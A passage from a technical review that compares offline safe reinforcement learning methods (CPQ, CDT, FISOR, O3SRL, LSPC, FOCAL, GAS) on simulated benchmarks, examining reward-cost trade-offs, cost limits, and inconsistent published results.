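| CPQ | 0.36 / 3.15 | 0.17 / 1.03 | −0.06 / 0.05 |

On SafetyGymnasium, cloning only the safe trajectories (BC-Safe) lowered the cost by about three quarters and the reward by about a fifth compared with cloning all of them (BC-All). However, three velocity tasks account for most of BC-All's excess cost. On the other 12 tasks, BC-All's average cost was 1.06, and it was within the limit on six of them. BC-Safe earned less reward on all six. On CarGoal1, for example, BC-All had a reward of 0.39 at a cost of 0.33, and filtering made the policy more cautious, lowering its reward to 0.24.

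CPQ exceeded the cost limit on some tasks and earned too little reward on others. On CarButton2, its cost was 12.5 times the limit. On the MetaDrive tasks, it had almost no cost, but its normalised reward was negative, meaning it earned less than the lowest recorded reward. Its cost on BulletSafetyGym averaged 1.03 times the limit, but ranged from 0.00 on AntCircle, where it also earned nothing, to 3.52 on DroneRun.

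Liu and colleagues also varied the amount of data. Most algorithms had lower costs with more trajectories, and CPQ was among the most sensitive to the change. DSRL includes a filter that discards low-cost, high-reward trajectories to imitate data from overly cautious or reckless policies. This filter could test the effect of skew more directly, but the main filter experiments varied only density and outliers.

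### Tight and loose limits

DSRL's averages over three cost limits can hide differences in how a method fails at tight and loose limits. In the GAS experiments, Liu and colleagues reported results separately for tight limits (10% to 30% of the highest recorded cost) and loose ones (70% to 90%). The next table gives averages over eight BulletSafetyGym tasks and five training runs.

| Method | Tight limits | Loose limits |
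|---|---|---|
| CPQ | 0.39 / 1.42 | 0.52 / 0.60 |
| COptiDICE | 0.59 / 2.26 | 0.63 / 0.50 |
| CDT | 0.67 / 1.12 | 0.80 / 0.76 |
| CAPS | 0.58 / 0.69 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| FISOR | 0.36 / 0.03 | 0.36 / 0.03 |
| GAS | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.86 / 0.87 |

At tight limits, GAS and CDT earned almost the same reward, but CDT exceeded the limit on five of the eight tasks and GAS on none. At loose limits, both were safe on every task, and GAS came closer to the limit and earned more reward. Much of that gain came from DroneRun, where GAS earned 0.89 and CDT 0.70, and AntCircle, where GAS earned 0.77 and CDT 0.65. On three tasks, their rewards differed by at most 0.02.

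Other methods outperformed GAS on some tasks. On BallCircle at tight limits, CCAC earned a reward of 0.77 at a cost of 0.35, while GAS earned 0.71 at a cost of 0.84. On CarCircle2, a SafetyGymnasium task, FISOR also earned a higher reward than GAS at a lower cost.

A weak response to the requested cost limit would be enough to explain both CDT's violations at tight limits and its unused budget at loose ones. Suppose that the highest recorded cost is 100 and that a model's actual cost is always 7 plus two thirds of the requested limit. At a limit of 10, the cost is 13.7, which is a violation. At a limit of 80, it is 60.3, which leaves a quarter of the budget unused. Averaged over the tight and loose limits in the GAS tests, the model's normalised costs would be 1.09 and 0.76 respectively, very close to CDT's 1.12 and 0.76.

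Several things could weaken CDT's response to the cost limit. If few recorded trajectories have a very low total cost, the network has to rely on higher-cost examples under a tight limit, and it may rely on lower-cost ones under a loose limit. Small imitation errors also add some cost at every limit, which can push the total over a tight one. The user also has to choose a reward target, and an ambitious target can push the cost above a tight limit, while a modest one can hold the policy back under a loose limit. On HopperVelocity, CDT's reward fell rather than rising, from 0.75 at tight limits to 0.70 at loose ones, and its normalised cost fell from 0.89 to 0.27.

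The same model, trained once on the same data, can violate a tight cost limit and leave budget unused at a loose one. Neither failure therefore shows that the data were too risky or too cautious.

### Judging a method built for zero cost

FISOR's average reward is the same in both columns because it is designed to avoid every violation rather than to meet a particular cost limit. Staying below a loose limit is therefore not by itself a fault, because an operator who cannot accept any collisions would not benefit from a policy that incurs costs up to a limit of 80.

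FISOR should instead meet its own standard of near-zero cost without giving up reward that another policy can earn at a similarly low cost. At tight limits, it mostly met the cost standard on the BulletSafetyGym tasks, with zero cost on six of eight. (The published average of 0.03 appears to be a mistake, since the eight costs average 0.08.) But it exceeded the tight limits on three of the four SafetyGymnasium Circle tasks, with costs of 1.23, 1.42 and 2.15, so it failed those three under either kind of constraint.

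The Circle results may understate the problem. FISOR's rewards match at the tight and loose limits, so the same policies probably produced both sets of results. If so, its normalised cost should fall by a factor of about 4.8 from tight to loose limits, because the limits are larger. On PointCircle1 it fell only from 1.23 to 0.92, which implies a cost per episode of about 40 at the tight limits and about 146 at the loose ones. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) separately found about 149, close to the higher figure.

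### Choosing the multiplier during training

Chemingui and colleagues developed O3SRL, a way to set the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. The usual method adjusts $\lambda$ according to an estimate of the policy's cost, which can be badly wrong offline. O3SRL chooses from a few fixed values of $\lambda$ (five between 0 and 5 in the main tests), which avoids a separate cost evaluation.

For the chosen value, O3SRL replaces each recorded reward with

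$$r'=r-\lambda\big(c-(1-\gamma)\kappa\big),$$

where $(1-\gamma)\kappa$ is one step's share of the discounted cost limit. An ordinary offline algorithm then makes ten updates with this reward. Next, a bandit algorithm, which learns from repeated choices among a few options, adjusts the probability of each $\lambda$. It favours values that give the current policy a low total of $r'$.

The bandit enforces the limit by moving towards the $\lambda$ that gives the lower total. Leaving out discounting, the reckless delivery policy, with a reward of 95 and a cost of 25 against a limit of 10, has a total of 95 at $\lambda=0$ and 20 at $\lambda=5$. The bandit therefore moves towards 5, which penalises cost more. The slow policy, with a reward of 40 and a cost of 1, has a total of 40 at $\lambda=0$ and 85 at $\lambda=5$, so the bandit moves towards 0.

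The researchers also trained policies with each $\lambda$ held fixed. The table shows their results on DroneCircle.

| Multiplier | Cost limit of 5 | Cost limit of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.90 / 18.18 | 0.90 / 2.27 |
| Second | 0.86 / 16.52 | 0.87 / 2.21 |
| Third | 0.55 / 2.47 | 0.82 / 1.88 |
| Fourth | 0.47 / 0.00 | 0.52 / 0.08 |
| Highest | 0.39 / 0.00 | 0.42 / 0.00 |
| O3SRL | 0.49 / 0.23 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

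With the same data and basic algorithm, changing only $\lambda$ took the policy from severely violating the cost limit to being overly cautious. At the limit of 40, every fixed value of $\lambda$ either broke the limit or left more than 90% of it unused, while O3SRL produced a policy that stayed within the limit and used more of it.

The main comparison used a cost limit of 5 on eight BulletSafetyGym tasks. O3SRL was the only method to stay within the limit on all eight, with an average reward of 0.51 and an average cost of 0.16. FISOR was safe on six tasks, with an average reward of 0.37, and CDT was safe on two. BC-Safe was safe only on CarRun, so training only on safe trajectories was not enough at such a strict limit.

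Two of these tasks also show that FISOR could be over-conservative by its own standard. On BallCircle, O3SRL had a reward of 0.62 at a cost of 0.06, while FISOR had 0.32 at zero cost. On AntCircle, O3SRL got twice FISOR's reward at zero cost. But on AntVelocity, FISOR got 0.89 at zero cost and O3SRL got 0.45.

O3SRL still depends on choices that are hard to check offline. When Chemingui and colleagues capped $\lambda$ at 2 instead of 5, the cost on DroneCircle rose from 0.23 to 13.32. At a cost limit of 40, the reward on that task was 0.45 with evenly spaced values of $\lambda$ and 0.65 with more of the values near zero. The convergence proof covers an average of the policies from all rounds, but the experiments use only the last policy. None of the experiments varies the share of cautious data.

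### Searching for reward among safe actions

LSPC separates the search for safety from the search for reward. Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, first train a network that turns a short code $z$ and the current state into an action. They weight each recorded action by

$$\exp\!\big(\eta\,(V_c(s)-Q_c(s,a))\big),$$

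where $Q_c$ is the action's predicted future cost, $V_c$ is a reference cost for that state, and $\eta$ controls how much the weights differ. Actions with unusually low predicted cost therefore count more, and codes near zero should produce mostly safe actions. A second network then learns which codes bring the most reward, but it can choose only from a small range around zero.

LSPC does not take the cost limit as an input either. The width of the range determines how cautious the policy is, and Koirala and colleagues call choosing this width a key limitation. Averaging over three limits, as DSRL does, they reported costs within the limit on all 28 tasks. The average reward and cost were 0.72 and 0.29 on MetaDrive, 0.40 and 0.27 on SafetyGymnasium, and 0.54 and 0.20 on BulletSafetyGym. Despite these low costs, LSPC did not always find the best available policy. On CarPush1, CDT earned a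 reward of 0.31 at a cost of 0.40, while LSPC earned 0.18 at a cost of 0.33.

Koirala and colleagues discuss skew only in a thought experiment about data with very few safe samples. They argue that, with enough training, even one safe sample should suffice. This is hard to rely on because their analysis of dataset size replaces an average over the states that the best policy visits with an average over the states in the data, on the grounds that the ratio between the two distributions averages 1. That does not justify the replacement if the errors are concentrated in states that are rare in the data, as they could be when the data are mostly cautious. For example, if the best policy spends half its time in states that make up 1% of the data, and the learned policy is wrong only there, the error is 0.5 by the first average and 0.01 by the second.

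*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* later introduced FOCAL, which combines FISOR's feasibility value with an action generator like LSPC's. FOCAL replaces the exponential weights $e^{A/\tau}$ used to train many policies, where $A$ estimates how much better an action is than the usual action in that state and $\tau$ is a constant. Overestimating $A$ by $2\tau$ multiplies the weight by about 7.4, so a few errors can dominate training.

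FOCAL instead adjusts the generated action $\hat a$ directly, while a penalty keeps it close to the recorded action $a$. The loss is

$$\|a-\hat a\|^2-\lambda_r Q_r(s,\hat a)\quad\text{or}\quad \|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda_h Q_h(s,\hat a).$$

The first version applies where the critic predicts that the robot can avoid every future violation, and moves the action towards a higher predicted reward $Q_r$. The second applies elsewhere and moves the action towards a lower predicted worst violation $Q_h$. $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_h$ set the size of these adjustments and do not change with the cost limit. At deployment, FOCAL generates 16 actions, rejects those it predicts will lead to a violation, and takes the most rewarding of the rest. If it rejects all 16, it takes the least dangerous one. It also generates less varied actions near a predicted violation.

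The FOCAL team used cost limits of 10 for SafetyGymnasium and 5 for the other two suites. FOCAL and FISOR both met the limit on all 26 tasks.

| Method | SafetyGymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.25 |
| LSPC | 0.49 / 1.29 | 0.43 / 0.32 | 0.59 / 1.22 |
| FOCAL | 0.47 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.70 |

FOCAL's advantage over FISOR was clearest on tasks such as CarCircle, where, at zero cost, its reward was 0.71 compared with FISOR's 0.40. On MetaDrive, FOCAL's cost was almost three times FISOR's, and its reward was no higher.

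The critic used for these results missed some violations and also raised false alarms. On the three tasks where violations occurred in the accuracy test, it classified the action as safe at 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that preceded or included a violation. Across five tasks, it classified the chosen action as unsafe at 9% to 32% of the steps with no violation in the rest of the episode. At those steps, FOCAL had found no action classified as safe, so it ignored reward, apparently unnecessarily.

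### Training on the lowest-cost trajectories

FOCAL's paper also contains the most direct test of low-cost data among these benchmark studies. The team kept only the 20% of trajectories with the lowest total cost and retrained FOCAL on three velocity tasks, with the cost limit still at 10. They could not use only zero-cost trajectories because these make up less than 3% of the datasets.

| Task | Average cost of the kept trajectories | All data | Lowest-cost 20% |
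|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 10.5 | 0.81 / 0.00 | 0.46 / 0.00 |
| HopperVelocity | 18.9 | 0.83 / 0.00 | 0.27 / 0.00 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 10.8 | 0.95 / 0.00 | 0.94 / 0.00 |

Reward fell on two tasks, and there were no violations on any task. This fits the idea that low-cost data make a policy over-conservative, but the new datasets were also 80% smaller. The team did not train on an equally small random sample for AntVelocity or HopperVelocity, so the smaller amount of data could explain some of the loss. For HalfCheetahVelocity, training on a random 25% of the data gave a reward of 0.90, so neither reduction mattered much there.

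The kept trajectories also had an average cost slightly above the limit on two tasks and almost twice the limit on HopperVelocity. They therefore still contained violations the critic could learn from, unlike the datasets of Xue and colleagues, on which FISOR exceeded the limit in every task.

### Conflicting results for the same method

Published scores for the same method, task and cost limit can differ greatly. The FOCAL and O3SRL comparisons both use a limit of 5 on BulletSafetyGym, with three training runs and 20 test episodes per run.

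| Method and task | FOCAL comparison | O3SRL comparison |
|---|---|---|
| FISOR on BallRun | 0.18 / 0.00 | 0.09 / 1.28 |
| FISOR on DroneRun | 0.30 / 0.55 | 0.31 / 2.52 |
| CDT on BallRun | 0.32 / 0.45 | 0.27 / 2.57 |
| CPQ on CarCircle | 0.49 / 4.48 | 0.71 / 0.00 |

In all four cases, the policy is safe in one comparison and unsafe in the other. Differences in settings or training runs may explain this. A new method's small advantage over a baseline is therefore weak evidence that the method is better, especially when the baseline figures come from an older paper. Many of the baseline figures in the LSPC comparison match the DSRL results from 2023.

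Results also disagree because papers use different cost limits. LSPC's cost on CarGoal1 is 0.40 in its own paper and 1.17 in the FOCAL comparison. The 0.40 is an average over DSRL's limits of 20, 40 and 80, and corresponds to about 14 violations per episode, which would score 1.4 at FOCAL's limit of 10. The stricter limit is therefore enough to turn this safe result into an unsafe one. It can't by itself explain the disagreement on CarButton1, where the two scores imply about 4 and 34 violations per episode. Papers also use "tight" for different limits. On AntCircle, the tight limits are 20, 40 and 60 in the GAS tests and 5 in O3SRL. GAS also normalises reward differently from the other papers.

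An average cost below the limit can hide violations on individual tasks. At tight limits in the GAS comparison, CAPS has a safe average cost of 0.69 but exceeds the limit on BallRun and DroneRun. In the O3SRL comparison, its eight costs average 0.99, but its cost on DroneRun is 5.70. One task can also push the average over the limit when the others are safe. In the DSRL results, BC-Safe averages 1.20 on MetaDrive because one task has a cost of 3.25, while the other two have costs of 0.14 and 0.21.

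Averages over training runs can hide failures in the same way. O3SRL's cost on DroneRun is 0.68 with a standard deviation of 1.18 over three runs. Since costs cannot be negative, two runs must have had a cost of about zero and the third about twice the limit. FOCAL's cost on CarGoal2 is 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10, which also requires one run at nearly twice the limit. An operator who trains and deploys a single policy could get one that exceeds the limit by this much.

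The choice of targets adds another uncertainty for GAS. Liu and colleagues chose reward targets for each task and usually changed them with the cost limit. On DroneCircle, they also requested a cost of 25 when the limit was 30. They found that GAS tolerates a range of reward targets, but in a real offline task nobody could test them beforehand.

The main limitation of these comparisons is that they change the algorithm and the handling of data together. GAS differs from CDT in its network, its shorter windows, its goals and its weights as well as its sampling, so its better scores do not measure how much harm uniform sampling did. BC-All and BC-Safe share an algorithm, but BC-Safe's dataset is smaller as well as safer. No benchmark table here keeps the algorithm and the rewarding trajectories fixed while adding increasing amounts of cautious data. All the tasks are simulated, and the DSRL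 team has called for real-world datasets.
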